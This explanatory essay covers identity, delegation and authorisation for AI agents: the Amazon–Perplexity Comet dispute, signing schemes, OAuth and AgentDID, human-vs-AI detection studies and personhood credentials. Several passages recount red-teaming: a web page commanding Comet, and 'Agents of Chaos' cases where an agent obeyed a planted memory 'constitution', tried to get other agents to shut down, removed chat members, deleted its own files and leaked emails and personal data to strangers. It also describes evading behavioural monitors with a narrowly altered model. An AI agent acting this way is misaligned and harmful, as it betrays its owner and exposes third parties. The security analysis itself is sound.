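In a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's agents were logging in to customers' accounts without notifying Amazon. Perplexity had agreed to halt an earlier use of agents in Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms. According to Search Engine Journal, the letter demanded that Perplexity stop disguising its Comet browser as Chrome and identify its agents openly. Perplexity answered that users had given Comet access to their own accounts, and that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

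Amazon says in its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, that it needs to know which visitors are agents because agents can act inside password-protected accounts, and it wants to make sure they don't endanger customers. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant", and people don't expect a human assistant to tell a shop whom they are buying for.

The comparison between Comet and a human assistant is weaker than it looks, because a flaw in Comet affects everyone who uses it rather than a single employer. Staufer and colleagues note that security researchers found several flaws in Comet in 2025, including one that let a malicious web page give it commands. If Comet identified itself, Amazon could limit its access while Perplexity repaired the flaw.

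Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). On 9 March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction, an order against Comet's purchases while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the order on 4 August.

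The appeals court's reasoning depends on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. Its assistant takes screenshots of those pages, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others that the judges found persuasive.

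The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They added that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

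The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide. The court limited it to the meaning of "access" and the facts before it, left other kinds of claim open, and said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its site through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon might now pursue Comet's users instead. He sees a dilemma. If every website could enforce such terms, people would risk legal trouble by browsing without checking the rules first, but Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and it isn't obvious why the law should ignore them.

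The ruling may not help agents that run somewhere other than the user's computer. ChatGPT Agent uses a browser on a hosted virtual computer, so the machine that contacts the website doesn't belong to the user. A court could find that OpenAI, which also signs the agent's requests, is accessing the site.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but on 10 September the court left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of wrongly describing to the appeals court what its servers do, Constantin reports. The ruling relied heavily on that description, so proof that the description was wrong could reopen the question of who accessed Amazon. As of that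 filing, no court had decided whether Comet must identify itself.

Signing would be awkward for Comet even if Perplexity agreed to it. If every copy of the browser contained the same private key, anyone could download Comet and extract the key. A separate key for each copy would let shops track individual customers, which Meunier and Major want operators to avoid. Perplexity could keep one key on its servers and sign the assistant's requests there, since the assistant already consults those servers, but it would then have to make sure that only real copies of Comet could obtain signatures.

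### Who decides which agents may use the web

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", much as food delivery apps do with restaurants. An agent that operates openly is easy to block if Amazon decides not to participate. Amazon blocked ChatGPT-User, which uses its own name, so an operator that expects the same treatment has a reason to keep its agent anonymous.

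An agent that doesn't identify itself can still be blocked. On the evening of 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaching Amazon's terms. If Amazon is right that Muse does not identify itself, it must have recognised the agent by other means.

Critics suspect that Amazon's motives are partly commercial. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports fears that Amazon's identification rules will act as a barrier to competitors. Perplexity calls the rules gatekeeping. Some of Amazon's complaints concern security. For example, it claims that Meta's agent Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. But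 Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, which is a complaint about losing influence over shoppers.

Web Bot Auth itself doesn't require developers to register anywhere or ask a website's permission. Any developer with a domain can publish a key directory and start signing requests. This removes one advantage of large companies, since a start-up can sign from a rented machine and doesn't need to buy its own IP addresses.

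But a valid signature from an unknown address gives an agent no privileges unless a website grants them, and the draft deliberately leaves out how websites should decide which agents to trust. A shop with three employees won't investigate thousands of agents, so it will probably accept whatever list its proxy company offers. If a handful of companies maintain the lists for most of the web, an agent they leave out will be blocked from most websites. Lists of names and addresses already give those companies some of this power. Signatures would make the lists more accurate, so websites would be more tempted to rely on them.

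Websites could reduce the gatekeepers' power by judging unknown signed agents on their behaviour instead of refusing every agent that isn't on a list. For example, they could give an unknown agent a modest request limit that rises over time. This would help a new agent at a small shop that has no reason to keep it out, but it wouldn't help Perplexity at Amazon, because Amazon already knows who Perplexity is and doesn't want its agent in the store.

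## Tying an agent to the person or organisation behind it

A clinic that knows which company runs an AI agent still doesn't know which patient sent it, or what that patient allowed it to do. Web Bot Auth signatures don't include either piece of information, and one company may run agents for millions of people. The clinic needs to know which patient an agent is booking an appointment for, and whether the patient agreed to let the agent request their medical record.

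### Agents that look like their users

Personal agents often work through the user's own accounts. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dot agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the agents can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse works across a person's apps from a virtual machine with its own browser. Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both agents can use their owner's emails, logins and calendar.

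Suppose a patient, Ana, gives such an agent the password to her clinic's website. The clinic can't distinguish the agent from Ana, so it lets the agent do anything her account allows, including booking appointments and reading her test results. Meta says that each person decides how much access Muse gets, but the clinic can't see what Ana chose in Meta's settings, so it can't enforce her limits. If someone cancels her operation, the clinic can't tell from its logs whether Ana or the agent did it.

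Users can have a reason to prefer that their agents not identify themselves, just as operators do when shops block identified agents. The restaurant booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A clinic that wants agents to identify themselves therefore has to let identified agents do something useful.

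### A grant to book but not to read

The alternative is delegation, in which a principal gives an agent limited authority to act under its own name. Suppose Ana wants her agent to book one appointment before 28 September, but not to read her records. A delegation could work like this:

1. **Enrolment.** The clinic links Ana's public key to her patient file, perhaps when she shows her identity card at reception. Without this step, anyone could sign a grant in her name.
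2. **Grant.** Ana's phone signs a short statement that names the agent's public key, the clinic, the permitted action and the expiry date.
3. **Presentation.** The agent sends the grant with its booking request. It signs the request and a fresh random number from the clinic, so a thief who copies the grant can't use it without the agent's private key.
4. **Check.** The clinic's software checks both signatures, the expiry date and whether the grant permits the requested action. If everything passes, it books the appointment.
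5. **Revocation.** If Ana changes her mind, she publishes a signed withdrawal at an address given in the grant. The clinic has to look there before it acts, because the grant itself still looks valid.

If the agent now asks for Ana's last blood test, the signatures and date are valid, but the clinic refuses because the grant doesn't cover records. The clinic enforces this limit, so it holds even if an attacker has hijacked the agent with hidden instructions. However, a hijacked agent could still book the wrong appointment.

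The limit also depends on how well the clinic's software separates the two actions. If the booking page lists Ana's previous visits and the reasons for them, an agent permitted only to book will still see part of her record. Because the grant is for one appointment, the clinic also has to track whether the agent has already used it.

### Impersonation and authorisation, defined

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues formally define both terms in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026). An agent impersonates someone if it presents that person's or agent's identifier with a cryptographic proof that passes the check. The paper proves that an attacker without the victim's private key has a negligible chance of doing this, provided the signature scheme is sound and no two agents share an identifier.

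This definition of impersonation is narrower than the ordinary one. A fraudster with a look-alike name isn't impersonating anyone under it, because the identifier is the fraudster's own. A stranger who types a false name into a chat where nobody checks a proof isn't either. But the definition applies even when the person consents, so if we extend it from keys to passwords, it covers Ana's own agent when it logs in as Ana. That seems right from the clinic's side, since its logs record Ana as the visitor when it was her agent.

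For authorisation, Ramil and colleagues require four things. A user *u* has authorised agent *x* to take action *p* at time *t* only if:

- *u* owns *x*, which makes *u* the accountable human;
- *u* has delegated *p* to *x* for some period;
- *t* falls within that period;
- *u* has not revoked the delegation.

In one example, Alice lets a trading agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates and can revoke the permission early. The definition includes no running total, so if the $50,000 limit applies to all trades combined, other software has to add them up.

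The ownership condition would be awkward for a clinic. If Ana's father wants her agent to book an appointment for him, he can sign a delegation, but he doesn't own the agent, so under the definition the agent has no authority. Clinics deal with parents, carers and adult children every day, so they would need to drop this condition or accept a chain of grants from the father to Ana and from Ana to the agent.

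A revocation may also take effect too late. Ramil and colleagues enforce authorisation through a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, and a revocation takes effect only when the network has finalised it. The agent could therefore complete one last action while the revocation is pending. For important actions, they suggest a compulsory delay longer than the network's slowest finalisation, so that a revocation sent before the delay starts always takes effect in time. This seems sensible for a large payment but excessive for an appointment, which Ana can cancel.

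### OAuth, Agent Cards and AgentDID

OAuth is the web's standard for limited access grants. People use it when they let one app read their calendar in another without giving it their password. In Ana's case, she would log in on the clinic's own website, which would show her what the agent is asking for. If she approved, the clinic's server would issue a token, a signed string that the agent sends with each request. An extension lets the token name the agent separately from the user, so its contents might read:

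```
{
  "sub": "patient-4711",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-17.agent.example" },
  "aud": "clinic.example",
  "scope": "appointments.book",
  "exp": 1790600000
}
```

The first line identifies Ana, and `act` (for "actor") identifies her agent. The other lines give the clinic, the permitted action and an expiry time on 28 September 2026. The clinic can now record that the agent made the booking on Ana's behalf.

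In this design the clinic signs the grant, not Ana. The clinic can easily revoke the grant by cancelling its own token. But Ana needs a login at every clinic, and each clinic has to recognise the agent's software. A thief can replay the token unless it is also tied to a key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens from misuse.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles a single delegation well but can't adequately verify a chain of them. Suppose Ana's agent delegates the search for free slots to a scheduling agent. The usual safety rule is that each grant in the chain may narrow the permissions but never widen them, so the scheduling agent can't gain access to Ana's records. This rule doesn't enforce limits on how many times a permission can be used. If Ana's agent passes on "book one appointment" to two helpers, neither has more authority than Ana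 gave, yet together they can book two appointments. To prevent this, the clinic would have to trace both requests back to the same grant and refuse the later one.

Several groups are working on extensions and alternatives. Flanagan's *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) identifies two independent proposals, both called AAuth. The one by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White extends OAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. An IETF group is developing AIMS, an architecture for agent identity. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April, it was still an individual submission with unfinished security sections.

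The OpenID Foundation has also proposed asking the user to approve an agent's actions on a separate device. Otsuka and colleagues object that people can't keep up with autonomous agents this way. Ana could easily approve one appointment on her phone, but if an agent asked her to approve hundreds of small decisions a day, she would probably start pressing "yes" without reading.

A2A, a protocol from Google, lets agents find each other and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, web address and skills. The publisher can sign the card so that others can detect alterations, but A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. The clinic could learn from a card that an agent is advertised as a medical scheduler, but not whether Ana sent it or whether it schedules well.

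*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave of how a malicious agent can dominate task allocation by misstating its abilities in its card, without faking its identity. Xu and colleagues therefore want to check what an agent can currently do as well as who it is.

AgentDID gives each agent a decentralised identifier (DID). The agent's controller generates a key pair and registers the identifier on a blockchain, where anyone can look up the public key. An issuer then signs verifiable credentials, which are statements about the agent, such as its permissions. To prevent replay, the agent signs its credential together with a fresh random number from the verifier. The verifier also asks for evidence of the agent's current state, such as its context or workload. In tests on an Ethereum test network, delays stayed within seconds and fees below one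 dollar.

Xu and colleagues call this authentication "trustless", but they assume that the controllers and issuers do their jobs correctly. The clinic would still have to decide which issuers to trust, much as an army has to decide whose endorsements of an emblem to accept. The protocol also has no separate role for the patient. Ramil and colleagues give the human owner a role, as the issuer of a delegation credential that names one agent.

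| Design | What it ties together | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth with a named actor | A user's consent, an agent's registered name, a scope and an expiry time | Which model is running, and what happens further down a chain of agents |
| Signed A2A Agent Card | A description of an agent and the key that signed it | Whether the description is true, and whom the agent acts for |
| AgentDID | An agent's identifier, its key, signed claims about it and some evidence of its current state | Whether the issuer is honest, and which principal gave the order |
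| Ramil and colleagues' framework | An agent's key, a human owner, a time-limited permission and a registered model | Changes to the agent that monitoring doesn't pick up |

### The same key on a changed agent

An agent can keep the same key or registered name while nearly everything that shapes its behaviour changes. Otsuka and colleagues list the agent's instructions, persona, tools and credentials as changeable, and operators can replace the model too. Forlini reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks to different models to save computing power. Ana's agent might use one model to choose an appointment and another to write to the clinic. A grant that named a single model would then fail when the agent was routinely switched to another to save computing power.

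Memory can change an agent just as much. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent's instructions and memory in text files the agent can edit. A researcher persuaded Ash, someone else's agent, to help write a "constitution" and save a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the linked document and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When the researcher added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the chat server.

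None of this required a new model or a stolen key. The link in Ash's memory stayed the same, so checking that file would not have revealed the new rules. Ash also shared the document with other agents without being asked.

Ramil and colleagues try to detect a replaced model by its behaviour. The operator registers a hash of the model but keeps the model secret, so nobody else can check the hash later. Verifiers monitor behaviour such as response time and how often the agent refuses requests. In one example, an agent is registered as answering within 200 milliseconds, but verifiers measure 220. This raises an alarm, although an overloaded server could also cause the delay.

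The proof that monitoring detects a swap applies only if the new model changes at least one monitored measure by more than a set tolerance. An attacker who stays within every tolerance goes unnoticed. A model altered to misbehave only when it handles Ana's records would probably pass, since its average speed and refusal rate would hardly change. AgentDID's check of the current state would catch some outdated claims, but an agent can report its state accurately and still follow a malicious instruction.

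Tying the grant to an accountable person and limiting its scope and duration is probably more practical for the clinic than insisting that the agent never changes. The clinic can't know whether someone has tampered with the agent's memory since Monday. But if the grant covers one appointment and expires on Friday, tampering can't do much damage at the clinic.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

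Delegation also fails if a stranger can give the agent orders in the principal's name. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to mislead or break a small group of agents. Each agent had an owner, an email account, Discord access and control of its own virtual machine. Some ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5.

In the test, a researcher's first attempt to pose as the owner of an agent called Ash failed. The researcher asked Ash for sensitive information about other people, and Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris", but Ash noticed that the account's permanent user number had not changed and refused again.

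The takeover already described then happened in a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation and did not check the user number. Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations. Storing the owner's permanent user number in the agent's instructions would help on Discord. But an agent that also takes orders by email or on other platforms would need a proof of ownership that works on all of them, such as a signature.

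Other researchers didn't need a false identity. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 carried out most of a stranger's requests, including running commands and transferring files. When another researcher claimed to be in a hurry, Ash handed over a list of 124 emails with senders and subjects, then the full text of nine unrelated to the researcher. One agent refused to arrange a meeting with its owner because the request seemed suspicious, but revealed the owner's private email address while refusing. In these cases, a better identity check would have helped only if the agents also had a firm rule about whose orders to follow.

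The wording of a request also mattered. An agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent forwarded it with the number, bank account and medical details included. Ana's clinic would face the same problem if it let the agent decide what counts as reading a record, so the clinic's own software should decide that.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not measure failure rates. The agents also had unusually broad access to their machines, and newer models may be more careful. But the successful spoof depended on what Ash could see in the new channel, and a more capable model would lack the same information unless someone told it how to recognise its owner.

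There is less evidence about attackers who pose as another agent. In the simulated privacy attacks mentioned earlier, agents posed as people, and Trustwave's malicious agent used its own name but lied about its skills. *Agents of Chaos* shows that agents can mislead each other without impersonation, as when Ash passed on its corrupted constitution. Agents can also protect each other. In another case, one agent warned a second that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two then agreed on a safety policy.

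### NIST's project and the agents it leaves out

NIST began consulting on identity and authorisation for AI agents in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to link the agent's identity to the human who approved that action. They also ask how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They plan to build on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which is used to issue short-lived credentials to running software.

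The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The project page now calls AI agents "SI agents", for Super Intelligence. In October, NIST published the second post in its blog series on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

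The project may not help Ana's clinic for some time. Booth and colleagues limit the first effort to agents inside organisations, where an employer can see both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though later rounds could cover public-facing and individual agents. A hospital could use the first results for its own assistant, but not to check the personal agents that patients send.

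Some external agents will never carry a grant, because the people behind them don't want to be identified. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing such agents by planting distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. If an agent is running a romance scam, for instance, the victim's replies can contain the canary. If the agent uses a model hosted by an AI company, the company could presumably search its records for the canary and find the customer's account. This would not work for an agent whose model runs on its owner's computer, and an account opened with a stolen identity would lead investigators to the wrong person.

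## Telling humans, AI agents and scripts apart

An AI agent without a signature or a grant can try to pass as a person. Suppose a caller tells Ana's clinic that she is Ana's sister and asks when the operation is. The receptionist has no key to check, so he has to judge by how the caller sounds. Recent experiments with text, voice and video suggest that such impressions are weak evidence of whether someone is human.

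### How well people recognise AI

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 of these games, played by 284 people and lasting up to five minutes each. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it had instructions to act as an introverted young person who used slang, and in 36% without that persona. Guessing would have given 50%. The 73% figure is the relevant one for fraud, because a fraudster will write a persona.

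More time helped little. In 15-minute games with another 205 people, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. They took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human in only 17% of games, so they weren't just guessing. Knowing about language models made no consistent difference. Most interrogators made small talk, but questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though Jones and Bergen can't say whether those tricks worked or whether skilled interrogators happened to use them. Both tricks would also be hard for a receptionist to use with a patient's family.

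*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested the expectation that Finnish language and culture would give a model away. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. That is too few games to establish a rate, but the results show no sign of the expected advantage.

People do somewhat better with recorded voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, but only 61.3% of those from commercial voice services, which fraudsters can easily use. They also called 35.9% of the real recordings fake, up from 27.3% in a similar study in 2021. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech. That may be right, but the players were self-selected and at least some of the real recordings were new, which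 could explain part of the change.

At these rates, a listener's verdict is weak evidence. Listeners called 71.2% of fakes fake, but also 35.9% of real recordings, so the verdict "fake" only roughly doubles the odds that a recording is fake. If one in 100 callers to the clinic is an AI, a caller who sounds fake to the receptionist still has only about a 2% chance of being one. A valid mark that impostors rarely have can easily multiply the odds that a caller is genuine by 100.

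AI voices may be even harder to tell from human ones in scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short recordings of four scam scripts to 22 people, who correctly identified the voice as AI or human only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The sample is tiny, and the two human speakers were reading scripts with every "uh" and "um" written in, which may have made them sound artificial.

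*Human or Machine* (2026), however, tested spoken dialogue and found that people judged the most convincing AI system human 38% of the time, against 87% for human speakers in English and 70% in Chinese. A spoken conversation was evidently harder to fake than a recorded clip. But the systems tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

*Sure Enough to Share* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed 973 US adults silent video clips of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, almost exactly matching their average prediction. However, they overestimated their rank against other people by about 13 percentile points, and those who were too sure of their judgments were more willing to share the clips. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people recognised only 43% of clips generated from text, but 79% of those that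 animated a still image. The second figure is mildly reassuring, because someone imitating a real person would probably start from a photograph. Still, neither study tested a live video call from someone the viewer knew.

### Imitations of named people

In mid-June 2025, someone used an AI-generated voice to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025), the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. The State Department warned all its embassies and consulates in a cable dated 3 July. In *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, Lee (2025) reports that one official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

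Lee also describes an earlier case in which someone impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls and texts to prominent people. The impersonator seemed to have the contacts from her phone. Some recipients heard a voice like hers, but the calls did not come from her number.

The phone number was better evidence than the voice. Ana's clinic can likewise hang up and call the sister at the number in Ana's file. A cloned voice won't help an impostor who can't answer that number, but the check fails if a thief has taken the number over.

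Companies face the same problem with larger sums at stake. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that three people were charged in the US over an alleged scheme to imitate executives and lawyers by voice and video.

### Why CAPTCHAs have weakened

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, automated tests that people find easy and programs find hard, such as reading distorted letters. These tests work only while there is a task that nearly everyone can do and no available program can. AI has narrowed the gap between what people and programs can do, and making the puzzles harder shuts out people with poor eyesight or little patience. Attackers can also pay a service to solve the puzzles, as Xu and Li (2026) note in *Proof-of-Agentness*.

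The alternatives have problems too. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, go through them:

- **Behaviour.** Websites can look for visitors who don't browse as people do, but AI agents may learn to imitate the signs.
- **Payment.** A fee makes thousands of accounts expensive, but it burdens poorer users most and doesn't stop profitable fraud.
- **Phone numbers and email addresses.** One person can get many of them.
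- **A selfie with an identity card.** AI can fake the picture, and an honest user has to reveal far more than the fact of being a person.

### One credential, many pseudonyms

Adler and colleagues instead propose a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. It builds on anonymous credentials, an idea from the 1980s, and must meet two requirements.

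An issuer gives each person at most one credential, so it has to check for earlier enrolments. To limit theft and transfer, the credential must expire or its holder must periodically prove their identity again.

The holder also appears under a different pseudonym at each service. A forum can recognise a returning member and refuse a second account, but it can't link that member to their account at a shop. This has to hold even if the forum, the shop and the issuer pool their records. Ordinary electronic identity cards don't offer this. Estonia's card, for example, lets people sign contracts online but isn't meant to hide who is signing.

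The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography, as was the case in 2024. Enrolment therefore needs an offline step, such as appearing in person or presenting a physical document. The assumption about cryptography looks less safe after the weaknesses AI models found in 2026, so an issuer starting today would need a scheme it could replace quickly.

### A proof with two people

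A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose an issuer has enrolled only Ana and Ben. Each of their phones picks a secret number and gives the issuer a public key, which is the remainder when 2 raised to the power of the secret is divided by 47. Ana's secret is 5, and 2^5 = 32, so her key is 32. Ben's secret is 9, and 2^9 = 512, which leaves a remainder of 42, so his key is 42. The issuer publishes the two keys without names.

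Ana wants to show a forum that she knows the secret behind one of two public keys, 32 or 42, without revealing which. Her phone produces a real proof for her own key and a fake one for Ben's.

1. For her own key, the phone picks a random number, 11, and calculates 2^11 = 27.
2. For Ben's key, it works backwards. It picks a challenge, 8, and an answer, 16, and then calculates the opening number that makes them fit, which is 14.
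3. It sends the opening numbers 27 and 14 to the forum.
4. The forum replies with a random challenge, say 10. The challenges for the two keys must add up to this number. Ben's is already 8, so Ana's must be 2.
5. The phone calculates the answer for Ana's key from her secret: 11 + 2 × 5 = 21. It sends both challenges and both answers.

The forum checks that 2 + 8 = 10 and then tests one equation for each key:

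- Ana's key: 2^21 = 27 × 32^2. Both sides are 12 modulo 47.
- Ben's key: 2^16 = 14 × 42^8. Both sides are 18 modulo 47.

Someone who knew neither secret could fake one of the two proofs, but the forum's challenge would then determine the challenge for the other, which they couldn't answer without the secret. Faking both works only if the forum happens to choose the right total for the two challenges. The chance of that is 1 in 23 here, because the powers of 2 repeat after 23 steps, but it is negligible with numbers of realistic size. The forum can't tell whether Ana or Ben sent the proof, because Ben's phone could have produced the same numbers by using his secret and faking Ana's half.

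Each service has its own base number for computing pseudonyms. If the forum's is 7 and the shop's is 17, Ana's pseudonym is 7^5 = 28 at the forum and 17^5 = 34 at the shop. She gets 28 every time she tries to join the forum, so the forum can detect a second attempt. An extra equation for each key, with the same challenges and answers, shows that the pseudonym comes from an enrolled secret. With large numbers, nobody can feasibly work out that 28 and 34 share an exponent. The issuer can't either, provided Ana's phone chose the secret and never revealed it.

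This proof gets longer with every person on the list. In a system for millions of people, the issuer could instead sign each credential, and Ana would prove that she has a signed one without showing it.

### Who should issue them

An issuer needs a way to tell whether a person has enrolled before. Adler and colleagues mention government documents, biometrics and social graphs (records of who knows or vouches for whom), but don't favor any one of them.

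| Basis | How it stops a second enrolment | Who may be left out | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government records | One credential for each tax or identity number | People without papers, or whom the state refuses to register | A state can invent people or exclude opponents |
| Biometrics | Compares each new face, eye or fingerprint with earlier ones | People whose features the scanner can't read, or who refuse | Nobody can replace a leaked fingerprint |
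| Social graph | Existing members vouch that a newcomer is real and new | People with few contacts | A group can vouch for invented members |

Governments have a head start in issuing personhood credentials because they already keep registers of people. Adler and colleagues count the European Union's digital identity wallets among the projects with similar aims, and they call British Columbia's Person Credential particularly relevant. A company that relies on biometrics could enrol people across borders without waiting for any government, but they would have to trust it with data about their bodies.

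A service that demands a credential would lock out people whom no issuer will enrol. The usual solution is to accept several issuers, so that someone without a tax number can enrol another way. Because the limit is one credential per person per issuer, a forum that accepts five issuers lets one person open five accounts. That seems acceptable, since the forum's main problem is an operator with 5,000 accounts.

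The cryptography gives strong protection against surveillance through the credential itself, but not through other information. If Ana gives the forum and the shop the same email address, they can still use it to link her activity. Adler and colleagues also argue that without such credentials, institutions overwhelmed by AI may demand legal names and build a record of everything a person does online. This argument is persuasive for a service that would otherwise ask for a passport, but less so for a forum that asks for nothing today, where any credential is an extra burden.

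Issuers would also gain power, because they could shut a person out of much of the internet by refusing or cancelling a credential. Competition between issuers would help, but websites decide which issuers to accept, and small sites will probably copy large ones, as they may with lists of trusted agents. Services would gain power too, because the pseudonym that lets a forum keep out a banned spammer also lets it keep out someone it banned by mistake. Users would therefore need a way to appeal.

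### Lending a credential to an AI agent

The equations don't show who is using the secret. If Ana gives an AI agent her secret number, 5, the agent can calculate the same answers and the forum will accept them. Secure hardware could keep the secret inside her phone, but the agent could send its requests through the phone. Requiring Ana's fingerprint for each request would slow the agent down, but she could still touch the sensor every time.

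Unlinkability makes lending a credential harder to detect, because nobody can see that it has opened accounts at 300 services in an afternoon. A bank, by contrast, can notice one card in use in two countries. Regular checks that the original holder still has the credential only limit how long a sale lasts. The seller does take a risk, because if the buyer gets the pseudonym banned from the forum, the seller can't join it with that credential either.

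How much this matters depends on the threat the service faces. To run 10,000 false accounts on a forum, an operator would have to rent credentials from 10,000 people. At an invented price of $10 a month each, that would cost $100,000 a month, whereas email addresses cost almost nothing. The credential therefore makes mass deception expensive, even though some holders will sell theirs. It does little to protect Ana's clinic, because a fraudster needs only one call and, as a real person, can use their own credential.

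Lending a credential can also be legitimate, as when Ana wants her agent to join a waiting list that allows one place per person. Adler and colleagues see credentials as useful against agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve, since a credential can show that some real person is behind an account. The agent would still need a delegation to show what that person allowed.

### Scripts that pose as AI agents

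As more websites build pages and tools for AI agents, people who run ordinary scripts gain a reason to pass them off as agents. A language model uses computing power on every request it interprets, while a script can send thousands of junk requests for almost nothing. Signed requests don't solve this, because a script can sign with an operator's key too.

Several open-source projects have tried "reverse CAPTCHAs", which are meant to admit AI agents and keep others out. They ask the visitor to calculate a hash, list prime numbers or write text that meets a numerical rule. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) points out that a ten-line script can solve each of these tasks. The tests therefore keep out people without tools but let scripts through along with AI agents.

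Xu and Li's Proof-of-Agentness instead tests for language understanding, as evidence that a language model took part in an interaction. The website's software picks a report template, fills it with random names and values, and calculates the answer to a question about them. The visitor gets only the report and the question. In one example, measurements of six substances are scattered among irrelevant figures in a 624-word laboratory report, and the visitor must say which of two receptors had the higher value on one measure.

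Eight small, cheap models each answered the same 100 questions. They got 772 of 800 right, or 96.5%, with individual scores between 85% and 100%. An answer took an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and typically between one and six seconds. A simple script that matched keywords scored 21%, and another that looked for fixed sentence patterns scored 4%.

A hundred questions are plenty to show that these models beat these scripts, but they are much weaker evidence of how well a script would do if an attacker wrote it to solve these challenges. All the questions came from 35 templates, and Xu and Li concede that someone who learned the templates could solve the challenges with fixed rules. The website would have to keep replacing the templates.

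Even the keyword script can get through if visitors can retry. If its attempts are independent, it has a 69% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A website could require three correct answers in a row, which would cut the script's chance to about 1%. But the average model would then pass only 90% of the time, and the weakest of the eight would pass 61% of the time.

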